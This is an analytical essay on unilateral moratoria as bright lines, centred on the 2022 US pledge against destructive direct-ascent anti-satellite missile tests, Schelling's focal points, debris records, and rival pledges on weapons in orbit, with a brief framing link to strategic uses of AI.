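# Unilateral moratoria as a way to create bright lines: the 2022 anti-satellite test pledge and its lessons for strategic uses of AI

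## What a bright line is, and what the United States pledged in 2022

A unilateral moratorium is a halt that one state declares on one of its own activities, without a treaty and without waiting for other states to agree. The state keeps the capability, and the halt may or may not have an end date. On 18 April 2022, the United States declared such a moratorium on destroying satellites in missile tests and called on every other state to make the same commitment.

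The declaration was an attempt to draw a bright line, which is a limit so clear that all sides can tell whether anyone has crossed it. A park rule against dogs is a bright line, but a rule against badly behaved dogs is not, because people can disagree about what counts as bad behavior. A unilateral declaration is any public commitment by one state that does not depend on others signing anything, and a moratorium is one kind of commitment a state can make this way. Such declarations could also be used to limit strategic uses of artificial intelligence (uses by a state that could shift the balance of power or start or widen a war), which no general treaty covers either.

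### Why "none" is easier to see than "not too many"

People can often agree without speaking to each other if one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called that option a focal point, which parties settle on because each expects the others to notice it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) tried the idea on an informal sample of people with a set of puzzles. In one puzzle, two opponents each commanded troops on the same map and had to draw, without consulting each other, the line their troops would occupy. If the lines overlapped or left a wide gap, there would be a battle. Of the 22 people who held one of the two positions, 14 drew their line exactly along the river. The 15 people in the sample who ignored the river drew 14 different lines. A road might have served as well, but the map had several roads and only one river, so a player who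 chose a road still had to guess which one.

Schelling applied the same point to nuclear weapons. He recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that by the end of the 1950s engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs, and some military planners thought the taboo on large nuclear weapons should not apply to small ones. He answered that size makes a poor limit because it varies continuously, as do range, targets and means of delivery. The plainest version of his argument is in his later book *Arms and Influence*, in passages reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). "No nuclears" is a simple rule, whereas "some nuclears" raises questions such as why ten should be allowed but not eleven, or how near a village they could be used if they were allowed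 only against troops in the field. He reasoned the same way about poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War kept off the battlefield. Each side could expect the other to settle on "no gas", and he thought any rule permitting a little gas would have been much harder to reach by guesswork.

A limit of this kind holds partly because violations are easy to detect and partly because each side fears what would follow one. Once one side uses even a single small nuclear warhead, the other cannot tell where the use will stop, and neither can count on agreeing on a new limit in the middle of a war. Exceeding a cap of ten warheads would give no comparable warning, because using eleven looks much like using ten.

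Schelling offered little direct evidence for this. He proposed a test in which several people separately write down a restriction on nuclear use, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize if all the versions match. He predicted that people who wrote something simple and all-or-nothing would find others who had written the same thing, and that the rest would find few or none. He reported no results, and he acknowledged that the exercise could not prove which limits would be stable in a real war. The closest thing to data is the map puzzle, in which all the players wanted to avoid a clash.

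One drawback of a bright line is that it prohibits harmless cases along with harmful ones. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills by radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings, objected to it in the 1960s and again in the 1970s partly because it was small. They argued that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use a larger weapon, which would weaken the threshold against using nuclear weapons. Plans to dig canals with nuclear explosives also met the objection that they would weaken this threshold.

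Some bright lines follow boundaries that everyone already recognizes, and states can observe them without a treaty. During the Korean War, for example, the United States did not bomb beyond the Yalu River, which separates Manchuria from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to American targets, so that their raids counted as North Korean ones.

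Other bright lines have to be created, and the one around nuclear weapons took decades to form. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told colleagues that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false and that the government must somehow get rid of the taboo. Within weeks an official policy document described nuclear weapons as being as available for use as other munitions. Schelling remarked of a similar American statement to the NATO allies, "Saying so cannot make it so." In his account, the taboo survived because states continued to abstain from using nuclear weapons. By 1964 President Johnson could point to nineteen years in which no state had used the bomb, and the length of that record had become a reason not to break it.

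Two puzzles in *The Strategy of Conflict* suggest that a government may still be able to create a line by proclamation. In one, two players had to pick the same letter out of five to win anything, and each letter paid them different amounts. One player proposed the letter R, and the referee then cut off communication. Eight of the nine people who received the proposal chose R, although it paid them $2 and another letter would have paid $5. In the other puzzle, a mediator with no power over anyone suggested how to divide $16 between two quarrelling players, and all 15 people in the sample wrote down his split. A suggestion can become the focal point simply because it is the only one the players have, even when it comes from an interested party.

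Players in those puzzles had a strong reason to follow any visible suggestion, though, because they won nothing if they failed to match. A state that ignores another state's declaration about missile tests gives up no immediate reward. Schelling did think formal commitments could matter, and he argued in his Nobel lecture that if nearly 200 states ratified a ban on nuclear *testing*, the symbolic effect would add enormously to the convention against nuclear *use*. But he was describing a treaty with that many parties, and the United States was at first alone in making its 2022 declaration.

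### Five satellites and their debris

An anti-satellite (ASAT) weapon is made to disable or destroy satellites. A direct-ascent weapon travels to its target from the ground, sea or air without entering orbit, whereas a co-orbital weapon enters orbit first and attacks from there. The Secure World Foundation, an American group that tracks military activity in space, describes a direct-ascent attack in *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" above the atmosphere and releases it. The vehicle finds the satellite with its own sensors, corrects its course and rams the satellite at very high speed. Most of the vehicle's debris falls back to Earth because the vehicle never moves fast enough to stay in orbit, but many of the satellite's fragments remain in orbit.

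Those fragments cross the paths of everyone's satellites, including those of the state that fired. A piece the size of a basketball would destroy a satellite, and one as small as a grain of sand could do serious damage, according to *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Ongoing Work to Establish Norms* (2022), the speech that announced the American pledge. Operators can steer around only the pieces they can track, which *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (Secure World Foundation, 2024) defines as those larger than about 10 centimeters. Most fragments are smaller. On the day of the Russian test in 2021, U.S. Space Command reported more than 1,500 trackable pieces and expected hundreds of thousands of smaller ones (*Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*, 2021).

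Debris can also create more debris when a fragment hits a satellite. The OECD's *Managing Vulnerabilities, Dependencies and Sustainability Risks of the Space Economy* describes the debris population as already becoming self-generating, with around 45,860 objects under regular tracking. Even without a collision, more objects mean more avoidance maneuvers for every operator with satellites nearby.

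Since 1985, four states have destroyed satellites with direct-ascent missiles, the United States twice. The American and Chinese figures below are from the Secure World Foundation's two fact sheets. The Russian debris count is from Secure World Foundation (2023), and the altitude of the Russian intercept is from Panda (2021), *The Dangerous Fallout of Russia's Anti-Satellite Missile Test*. The Indian altitude and debris count are from a companion page by the foundation. Secure World Foundation (2022) calculated how long the debris from the two American intercepts lasted.

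| Date | State and target | Altitude | Pieces catalogued | How long the debris lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 1985 | United States, Solwind P78-1 | 555 km | 285 | 18.7 years |
| 11 January 2007 | China, FengYun-1C | 865 km | 3,536 | Decades, on current expectations |
| 20 February 2008 | United States, USA-193 | 240 or 270 km | 174 | 1.7 years |
| 27 March 2019 | India, Microsat-R | About 300 km | More than 100 | More than 3 years |
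| 15 November 2021 | Russia, Cosmos 1408 | About 480 km | Nearly 1,800 | About 300 pieces left in February 2023 |

Both altitudes for USA-193 come from the same fact sheet, one from its text and the other from its table. *Analysis of the Indian ASAT test on 27 March 2019* (2019) recounts how India's planners carefully chose the test's parameters so that the debris would re-enter the atmosphere within 45 days. NASA identified 400 pieces of debris from the test, of which just over 60 were at first large enough for the American military to track. Some fragments flew much higher than India had originally suggested, and one trackable piece was still in orbit three years later.

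Altitude matters a great deal. The low American intercept of 2008 left a small amount of debris that cleared in under two years, while the Chinese one, more than three times as high, left the worst debris on record. The Indian case is still a good argument against a rule allowing careful tests at low altitude, which a government might prefer for this reason. Such a rule has the same problem as one allowing "some nuclears," because nobody could check whether a test had produced "only short-lived debris" until they saw how long the debris stayed in orbit.

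One count from early 2022 lists 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968. Most of those missing from the table are Soviet co-orbital tests from the Cold War. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) puts the debris from all tests by the United States, Russia, China and India at 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The five intercepts above account for about 5,900 of the 6,904, and the Chinese test alone produced half of the total. Samson and Brett (2026), who edited the report, argue in *The Counterspace Surge* that the number of pieces still in orbit is a reason not to hold such tests at all. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, singles out the Chinese and Russian tests for the two outsized debris clouds they created in low orbit, the busy region nearest the Earth.

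### From the Russian test to the Vandenberg speech

The Russian test prompted the American pledge. On 15 November 2021 a Nudol missile from Plesetsk, in northern Russia, struck Cosmos 1408, a dead military satellite that had been in orbit since 1982 (Bugos 2021, *Russian ASAT Test Creates Massive Debris*). Astronauts on the International Space Station took shelter, and one of them, the American Mark Vande Hei, waited in an escape capsule in case debris hit the station. Russian cosmonauts were also aboard. Russia denied that the debris was a danger (Harris 2022, *Axios*). Two days after the test, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called for international norms to prevent another.

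Within weeks of the Russian test, on 1 December 2021, Vice President Kamala Harris chaired the administration's first meeting of the National Space Council, the White House body that coordinates space policy, and called the rules and norms that govern space probably one of its most important subjects (Harris, 2021, *Remarks by Vice President Harris Before the Administration's Inaugural National Space Council*). She told the National Security Council staff to work out proposals with the Defense and State Departments. The pledge was the first result, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022), which cites the Russian test and the Chinese test of 2007 as the reasons for it but does not mention the American intercepts of 1985 and 2008.

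Harris made the announcement on 18 April 2022 at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. She said that "the United States commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing", and each adjective narrows the commitment. She called on all nations to join, whether or not they had a space program, and said that the United States would work to establish the commitment as an international norm. The speech did not signal a retreat from military space, since she had earlier praised the administration's budget proposal as the largest single increase in military space capability in American history.

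No international legal framework prohibited the anti-satellite missile tests that the United States pledged not to conduct, as Panda and Silverstein (2022) noted in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, which welcomed the pledge as a voluntary moratorium and a clear line. Talks on such a framework had been stuck for years. The United States had long been wary of binding limits on anti-satellite weapons, partly because they might restrict its missile defenses, as Kimball (2022) explained in *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*. Russia and China were promoting a draft treaty against the use of force on objects in space, but neither would acknowledge direct-ascent missiles as space weapons. A unilateral declaration needed no other country's agreement and could take effect the same day.

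The pledge also bound no other state. France, which had never carried out a destructive test, welcomed the American move three days later but said it would keep pressing for a legally binding ban on everyone, implying that one government's promise is not yet a rule. In Schelling's terms, a limit gets its authority from what the parties expect of one another, and on 18 April 2022 the United States could change only what others expected of it. The pledge tested whether a state can make a line by announcing it, and what has to happen after the announcement before rivals treat it as one.

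## Choosing the act to renounce

Before a government words a pledge, it has to choose what act to give up. In April 2022 the United States renounced one kind of anti-satellite test, though it could have renounced anti-satellite weapons altogether, attacks on satellites, or the placing of weapons in orbit. The choice was good in most respects but weak in one, which is why some critics think the pledge was too easy.

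Five tests help to tell whether an act will make a good bright line.

1. The act either happens or does not. If it comes in degrees, the parties have to agree on a degree, and they are back to arguing about ten warheads or eleven.
2. Other states can see it and can tell who did it. Otherwise a state can cross the line in secret, or deny having crossed it. A state that keeps its word then gets no credit, because from outside its restraint looks the same as concealment.
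3. It harms many states, including the one that does it. The harm to others gives them a reason to join and to protest. The harm to itself gives the pledging state a reason to keep its word, which matters more for a unilateral pledge than for a treaty because no treaty partner can threaten to withdraw in return.
4. It has no innocent twin, meaning a harmless activity that looks the same from outside. If it has one, a violator can claim to have been doing the harmless thing, and a state that really was doing it will come under suspicion.
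5. The rivalry cannot easily go around it. If states can get the same advantage by other means, the line only moves the competition elsewhere, which is called substitution.

These tests are not equally important. An act must be definable and observable to serve as a bright line, but giving it up may be worthwhile in itself even if rivals can compete in other ways.

### The destructive missile test

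A kill vehicle either destroys a satellite or does not, so governments need not agree on how much testing is too much. A missile that passes close to a satellite without hitting it also tests the weapon, but it leaves no debris from the satellite, and the pledge clearly permits it.

Other states can also detect a destructive anti-satellite test. Destroying a satellite creates hundreds or thousands of pieces of debris large enough to track, and U.S. Space Command published its first debris count on the day of Russia's 2021 test. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation said in April 2022 that direct-ascent tests are "really easy to see and verify", SpaceNews reported. He contrasted this with older talks on space weapons, which had stalled for decades over how to define a space weapon and how to monitor one.

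Nobody seriously disputes who carried out such a test either. After its 2021 test, Russia disputed only whether the debris was dangerous. According to the same SpaceNews report, a senior Pentagon official complained at an online event in April 2022 that states define dangerous debris differently. Since a tester can always play down the harm, there is good reason to draw the line at the destruction of the satellite, which everyone can observe.

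Most other ways of attacking a satellite are harder to trace to an attacker. *Counterspace Capabilities* (Azcárate Ortega and Samson, 2025) sorts them by what they do to the target and how easily others can attribute them.

| Means | How it works | Damage | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent missile | Rams the satellite | Likely irreversible | Relatively easy |
| Co-orbital weapon, used to destroy | Rams the target, explodes near it or disables it with a robotic arm | Likely irreversible | Relatively easy |
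| Laser, high-powered microwave or electromagnetic pulse | Blinds sensors or damages circuits without contact | Reversible or irreversible | Can be hard |
| Jamming and spoofing | Drowns out a signal or substitutes a false one | Generally reversible | Difficult |
| Cyberattack | Intercepts or corrupts data, or takes over the satellite's controls | Generally reversible | Difficult |

Debris from a destructive anti-satellite test harms the tester along with everyone else. The crew that sheltered from the debris of Russia's 2021 test included Russian cosmonauts. The Pentagon's guidelines already required operators to limit long-lived debris, which is partly why the military supported the White House's pledge. Todd Harrison, a defense analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the United States would rarely if ever want to destroy a satellite this way, even in a war,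 because the debris would probably hurt the country more than the attack would help.

### How much a test is worth to the military

Harrison's argument was partly specific to the United States. He said the country had little need for a direct-ascent weapon, and if it ever did need one, "We already know we have it. We know it works." The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* extends the argument to other states. Missile defense interceptors and anti-satellite missiles need the same rocket motors, guidance and kill vehicles, and satellites are usually easier to hit. A satellite follows a predictable path that it can do little to change, and the attacker can choose when to strike, whereas a warhead may come at any time, surrounded by decoys. A state that can hit a warhead in space can therefore be fairly confident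 of hitting a satellite, and it can check the rest with simulations.

The essay gives three further reasons. Debris is permanent and indiscriminate, so a test may damage satellites that the tester's own conventional forces depend on, and may alienate partners even if the tester relies little on space. A test also makes a poor threat, because it is aimed at one rival but endangers every satellite operator, and everyone knows whom to blame. Finally, rivals learn little new from a test, since they already follow one another's interceptors through open sources, current wars and military parades.

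The weapon's reach is limited too. As a rule of thumb, a missile can lift its payload to about half its maximum range, so one with a range of 2,000 km can reach an altitude of about 1,000 km. Most early-warning satellites orbit at or near 35,786 km, beyond nearly every existing interceptor. The satellites within reach are mostly in low orbit, where operators increasingly spread their work over large constellations. Victoria Samson and Weeden argued in the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* that these constellations, and the growing ability to launch replacements quickly, leave the weapon with little military use.

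This argument is persuasive for the four states that have already destroyed satellites, but less so for a state that has never hit anything in space and has no missile-defense tests to learn from. It also doesn't explain why India shot down Microsat-R in 2019. India used an interceptor from its missile-defense program, so by this reasoning it could have proved the weapon without destroying a satellite. Its government evidently wanted more from the test than engineering data, and other governments may too.

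### Missile defense as a near twin

The same type of missile can serve as an anti-satellite weapon or as missile defense. China destroyed its FengYun-1C satellite with an SC-19 interceptor in 2007 and fired the same type at a ballistic missile in a defense test in 2010. The United States used a modified SM-3, a sea-based missile-defense interceptor, against USA-193 in 2008. Azcárate Ortega and Samson point out that any interceptor able to hit a missile outside the atmosphere could in theory hit a satellite, whether or not its owner intends to. A pledge to give up the weapon would therefore have restricted missile defense, which neither the United States nor its rivals were willing to limit.

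The United States avoided most of this problem by renouncing the act of destroying a satellite while keeping the missile. A missile-defense test does not look like the forbidden act, because its target never goes into orbit. The closest thing to an innocent case is the American shoot-down of a satellite in 2008, which the government justified as protecting people on the ground from the satellite's toxic fuel. The Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons*, published shortly before the shot, called that reason unpersuasive because no falling spacecraft had ever hurt anyone. Another government could still give safety as its reason, but everyone would know that it had destroyed a satellite and would argue only about its motive.

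### Where the line does badly

The destructive test does badly on substitution, because a state that gives it up can keep its missiles, fire them at ballistic targets, fly them past satellites, and work on every other means in the table above. The Pentagon official defended the pledge against Republican critics on these grounds, saying "we're not disarming" because the norm concerned behavior, not technological capability.

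According to Azcárate Ortega and Samson, states have only ever used non-destructive means against one another's space systems. Armies have jammed satellite navigation in several conflict zones, which has also disrupted civilian flights, and a cyberattack on satellite ground stations cut off the internet for tens of thousands of civilians. In 2022, a state that wanted to interfere with a rival's satellites had cheaper and more deniable options than striking one, and the pledge restricted none of them.

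### The draft treaty against weapons in orbit

Russia and China have long wanted a different line, a ban on placing weapons in space. In 1981 the General Assembly passed two resolutions on an arms race in space, one from the Eastern bloc seeking a treaty against placing weapons there, and one from Western states seeking a verifiable ban on anti-satellite systems. The division has lasted ever since. In February 2008 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, presented a draft treaty on behalf of Russia and China to the Conference on Disarmament, the arms control negotiating forum in Geneva, which can act only by consensus. The two countries' ambassadors submitted a revised text in June 2014 in *Letter dated 10 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (Borodavkin and Wu, 2014). Parties to the treaty would agree not to place any weapons in outer space and not to use or threaten force against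 one another's space objects.

"No weapons in space" is harder to apply than "no nuclears" because "weapon" is hard to define. The 2014 text defines a weapon in space as an object, or a part of one, that someone has "produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt other things, by any principle of physics. This definition depends on the object's purpose, which other states cannot see. Companies and space agencies are developing satellites that can approach others to repair them or to remove debris, sometimes with robotic arms, and the same satellite could cripple a target. Azcárate Ortega and Samson note that governments tend to judge such satellites by their owner, taking an ally's for a repair craft and suspecting a rival's of being a weapon. A definition based on purpose would not change those judgments.

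Verification would require an answer to the same question. The 2014 draft acknowledges the need for verification but leaves it to a possible later protocol. American diplomats had rejected this arrangement in the 2008 version. *Letter dated 19 August 2008 from the Permanent Representative* (Rocca, 2008), sent by the American ambassador to the Conference, included a government analysis of the problem. According to that analysis, a state could legally build orbital weapons and store them on the ground, ready to launch once it left the treaty. The analysis also cited Russian officials, who had themselves conceded in 2007 that verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons was unrealistic.

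The draft also does nothing about weapons fired from the ground. Rocca pointed out that the 2008 text covered only "hostile" acts, so it would arguably have allowed China's 2007 test against its own satellite. The 2014 revision made this plainer by defining the use of force as damage to the space objects of *other* states. The five satellites that missiles have destroyed since 1985 all belonged to the state that fired, so the treaty would have permitted all five tests.

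The United States was not a neutral critic. Rocca's analysis restated a thirty-year policy of opposing limits on American military activity in space, and the draft would have forbidden space-based missile interceptors. In 2007 an American delegate called debate on such treaties "a pointless exercise", according to the United Nations' *Several Speakers, Including China, Russian Federation, Warn Placement Of Weapons* (2007). But Samson and Weeden, who also faulted Washington for offering no alternative, agreed that the draft was weak, hard to define and without verification. The United States could also have kept the treaty from entering into force, because that required ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. SpaceNews reported that in September 2014 the American ambassador, Robert Wood, called the revised text "fundamentally flawed".

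Placing a weapon in orbit is a weak candidate for renunciation for another reason. The weapon does no damage until someone uses it, so other states have no harm to complain about and its owner has no debris to regret.

### Russia's promise not to be first

Russia made a unilateral pledge eighteen years before the American one. In October 2004, its ambassador Leonid Skotnikov told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "we shall not be the first to place any weapons in outer space" and called on other spacefaring nations to follow (Johnson, *PAROS discussions at the 2004 UN First Committee*, 2004). He traced the pledge to a Soviet promise of 1983 not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in orbit. In Geneva the following February, he described the new pledge as unilateral and unconditional, and hoped that similar statements by other states would form a "safety net" (UN Geneva,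 *Conference on Disarmament Hears Statements from Russian Federation, New Zealand, South Africa*, 2005).

Other states did follow, although slowly at first. The UN General Assembly's *No first placement of weapons in outer space* (2014), resolution 69/32, listed 11 states that had made the pledge. Its December 2025 resolution of the same title listed 37, including Russia, and RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026) gave the same figure in October 2026. Azcárate Ortega and Samson count 38 states behind the American pledge, almost the same number.

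The General Assembly has passed a resolution encouraging the Russian pledge every year since 2014. The first passed by 126 votes to 4, with 46 abstentions. The four opponents at the committee stage were Israel, Ukraine, the United States and Georgia, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Committee Approves Drafts on No First Placement of Arms*. By December 2023 support was almost unchanged at 127 votes, but opposition had grown to 51 and only 6 states abstained.

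Even with this support, it is hard to say what the 37 states have promised. Neither the 2014 resolution nor the 2025 one defines a weapon, so the pledge shares the draft treaty's central problem, and the draft at least attempted a definition. Despite Skotnikov's description, the word "first" also makes the promise conditional, since it lapses once some other state has put a weapon in orbit. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first is conditional in the same way, but everyone would know if someone had used one. Here each government would decide for itself whether a rival's satellite counted as a weapon, and therefore whether its own promise still held. The American commitment of 2022 did not depend on what anyone else did.

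The pledge on orbital weapons also failed to cover the danger that materialized. Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408 in 2021 without breaking the pledge, because the missile came from the ground and never entered orbit. *US Rejects Russia-Led UN Proposal to Limit Militarization of Space*, in The Moscow Times, reported that the American delegation had objected that the wording overlooked ground-based weapons when it voted against a resolution supporting the pledge. Russia seems to have had a better option, which was to renounce anti-satellite tests. In the same 2004 debate, another Russian diplomat, Anton Vassiliev, said that his country had consistently kept to its own moratorium on such tests, according to Johnson's notes from the interpreter. Russia later campaigned for the pledge on orbital weapons instead, and its moratorium, whatever it covered, did not prevent the 2021 test.

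China co-wrote the draft treaty and sponsored the 2014 resolution, but it is not on the 2025 list of states that have made the pledge. Of the four states that have carried out a destructive missile test, only Russia is on the list.

The wording of a commitment settles little, as a later dispute shows. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, amid concern that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Russia vetoed the resolution and complained that the Council had rejected an amendment against placing *any* weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Should Affirm Support for Outer Space Treaty Despite Russian Veto*. Russia thus used a broader, vaguer ban as a reason not to reaffirm a narrow one that was already law.

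The other episode concerns Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States announced in 2025, which is to include orbital interceptors. Russia and Belarus objected to them at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 and repeated their support for the pledge, Fakti.bg reported. The United States presents the interceptors as defensive, but they would count as weapons under the Russian-Chinese definition. If the United States deploys them, Russia can say that another country went first and that it is free to follow.

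### Whether an easy promise is worth making

One objection to the American choice is that the acts easiest to renounce matter least. If Harrison was right that the United States did not need the weapon and had no reason to test it, it gave up almost nothing by pledging not to. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some governments in UN talks have objected to the focus on testing because it leaves out the development, deployment and use of the weapons. More generally, a state is usually willing to forgo a self-damaging act because it has a better way to get the same result, so an act that does well on the criterion of self-harm will often do badly on substitution.

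One reply is that preventing another debris cloud like the one China made in 2007 would protect every satellite operator, even if states went on jamming one another's signals. The promise was also harder for some states to make than for others. Russia and China both voted against the 2022 resolution supporting it, which they would have had little reason to do if the promise required them to give up nothing.

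Supporters also argue that a narrow pledge can be a first step. Weeden called it a "very pragmatic starting point" in 2022 and hoped it might grow into a wider set of pledges or a binding agreement. He and Samson later proposed a treaty against destructive direct-ascent tests, arguing that states could define and attribute them fairly easily and build a verification system around them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes extending the ban to every test that creates debris, including tests of co-orbital weapons, and eventually pairing it with limits on interceptors.

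Nuclear testing is a partial precedent for a narrow ban leading to a wider one, though slowly and incompletely. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, and the nuclear powers moved their testing underground. A treaty against all nuclear tests followed in 1996, but it has still not entered into force because several of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

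The wider line has not yet been drawn in space. Samson and Weeden themselves thought a treaty was unlikely. The UN working group on responsible behavior in space, which met in 2022 and 2023, could not agree on a report, largely because of Russian opposition. A smaller group of government experts agreed in 2024 on a report about what a binding agreement might contain. It was the first such report on an arms race in space, but it is still far from a treaty. The United States also had reasons to be satisfied with the narrow pledge. Harrison listed restoring American leadership on norms in space and putting Russia and China on the defensive among its benefits, and the pledge could do both without a second step.

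## Wording the pledge and fixing its legal force

Once a government has chosen what to give up, it must describe that act without also ruling out things it wants to keep doing. It must also decide how long the promise lasts, whether it depends on what rivals do, and whether it creates a legal duty. In her sentence at Vandenberg, Harris described the act precisely but said almost nothing about the other questions.

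### The phrase word by word

The United States pledged not to conduct "destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". An act breaks the pledge only if it meets all five terms, so each term narrows the pledge.

| Term | What the act must involve | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive | The weapon destroys its target | Fly-bys, in which a missile passes close to a satellite without hitting it |
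| Direct-ascent | The weapon flies at its target from the ground, sea or air | Co-orbital weapons, including those that shatter their targets |
| Anti-satellite | The target is in orbit | Missile-defense intercepts, even those that take place in space |
| Missile | A rocket carries the weapon to the target | Lasers, jamming, spoofing and cyberattacks |
| Testing | The state is trying out the weapon | Building, keeping and deploying the weapon, and firing it in a war |

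The word "destructive" has caused little trouble, though it has been described in two ways. SpaceNews reported a ban on tests "that create orbital debris", whereas Harris, in the White House transcript, gave the example of Russia launching a missile to destroy a satellite. The two descriptions would give different answers if a missile disabled a satellite without breaking it up, but this is unlikely because a kill vehicle hits so fast.

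"Direct-ascent" matches the harm less well, because a co-orbital weapon that rams its target also scatters debris. Carpanelli's (2023) legal study, *Towards a Ban of Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Weapons Tests?*, concludes that the pledging states kept their right to test weapons in orbit as far as other law allows. Aaron Boley and Michael Byers, in *Statement on the US Destructive ASAT Missile Test Ban*, recall that the Outer Space Institute organized an open letter in 2021 calling for talks on a wider ban, covering every weapon that works by violent impact. The term does include all the usual launch platforms. The United States fired its 1985 direct-ascent missile from an F-15 fighter and its 2008 one from a ship.

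Some states that followed changed the wording. *Non-Legally Binding Political Commitments On Space Arms Control Norms* (Volynskaya, 2023) collects the texts of 35 national pledges. Canada's mission in Geneva said it was joining the American pledge but left out "direct-ascent", so on its face its promise also covers a missile fired from orbit. Australia committed "to never conduct" the tests. Japan's foreign ministry wrote that the government had "decided not to conduct" them, although Carpanelli quotes the Japanese ambassador in Geneva as saying that Japan "commits" not to. These governments probably all meant to promise the same thing, but unilateral pledges have no common text that would settle the matter.

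The word "testing" leaves the largest gap in the pledge. The Secure World Foundation's *Space Sustainability and Policy* (2025), a briefing for American leaders, points out that the moratorium does not prevent the United States from developing the weapon or even using it in a conflict. The word also leaves open who decides whether a shot was a test, and the United States had already fired one that was hard to classify.

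### Would the pledge have stopped Operation Burnt Frost?

USA-193 was an American spy satellite that stopped responding shortly after its launch in December 2006. By early 2008 it was falling toward Earth with about 1,000 pounds of toxic hydrazine fuel on board, and President George W. Bush ordered the military to destroy the satellite. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained on 14 February that the Navy would wait until the space shuttle had landed and the satellite was about to re-enter, so that the debris would fall quickly. On 20 February the cruiser *Lake Erie* hit the satellite with a modified missile-defense interceptor. The Pentagon said five days later that the strike had destroyed the fuel tank.

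Russia accused the United States of using the fuel as cover for a weapons test, and noted that satellites with toxic fuel had fallen before without anyone shooting at them. American officials replied that they had no need to prove the capability because the United States had destroyed a satellite in the 1980s, and that they had removed the special modifications from the remaining missiles and ships. Because the shot came thirteen months after China's test, many observers saw it as a response.

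Most of the pledge's terms fit the operation easily, since a missile flew straight from a ship to a satellite and destroyed it. The only real doubt is whether the operation was a test.

The Navy's 2008 shot at a satellite was arguably a test. Harris called Russia's launch a destructive test because of what the missile did, without asking why Russia had fired it. Journalists read the word the same way. CBS News' *White House commits to barring anti-satellite missile tests* mentioned the 2008 shot as a qualification to American criticism of Russia and China, and Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* called it a test. Whatever the motive for the shot, the Navy also learned from it that its interceptor could hit a satellite.

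The legal case against is stronger, and the pledge probably would not have forbidden Burnt Frost. An operation to remove a hazard is not a test in the ordinary sense, and lawyers read unilateral promises of doubtful scope narrowly, under a rule discussed below. Harris and the White House fact sheet condemned only the Russian and Chinese tests, so nothing in the announcement suggests that the government meant to disown its own action. This is awkward for a bright line because whether the pledge applies depends on the motive of the state that fired, and other states have to take its word for that.

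A drafter could address such a case explicitly. Later in 2008 the European Union proposed a code of conduct, which Carpanelli quotes, asking states not to damage or destroy space objects deliberately unless they did so to reduce debris or for an "imperative safety consideration". That exception would have allowed Burnt Frost, but it has the same weakness because the firing state judges what is imperative. A firmer sentence would be "we will not strike a satellite with a missile in peacetime", which would make compliance depend on what happened rather than on motive. The state would lose the option of firing in a real emergency, but that loss seems small if the Stimson Center was right that no falling spacecraft had ever hurt anyone.

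### How long, and on what condition

The American pledge took effect "as of today" and has no end date. With an end date, the government could have let the pledge lapse if rivals kept testing, instead of breaking it. An end date also gives other states a deadline for responding, and each renewal reaffirms the commitment. But rivals can wait out a short moratorium, and supporters must win the domestic argument again at each renewal. An end date is most useful to a state that cannot yet judge the value of what it is giving up. The United States had little reason to want one because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted, its moratorium largely codified what was already its policy in practice.

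The pledge is also unconditional, which critics object to more often. Global Security Review's *Two Years After the ASAT Test Ban* argues that the United States "unilaterally forfeited something of major significance for something trivial" without considering that its rivals would not reciprocate. A promise to refrain only while Russia and China did would have answered part of this complaint, because each of them would have had something to lose by testing.

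The Soviet promise of 1983 not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in orbit shows how a condition can go wrong. McGill University's *Commentary on the US commitment not to conduct direct-ascent anti-satellite testing* quotes the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, who halted such launches for as long as other countries refrained from "stationing in outer space" weapons of this kind. In September 1985 the United States destroyed its Solwind satellite with the missile from the F-15. According to Volynskaya, a former legal adviser to the Russian space agency, Moscow then declared itself free of the commitment, but said that it would go on refraining in practice. (The issue of *Pravda* she cites is from 5 September, eight days before the intercept, so the declaration may have been a warning.)

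The American test probably did not meet Andropov's condition, because the missile never entered orbit and so was not stationed there. Volynskaya reads the condition as covering missile tests as well, but she also observes that the Soviet government judged for itself whether circumstances had changed. A condition needs wording as clear as the promise it limits, or the promise no longer draws a bright line.

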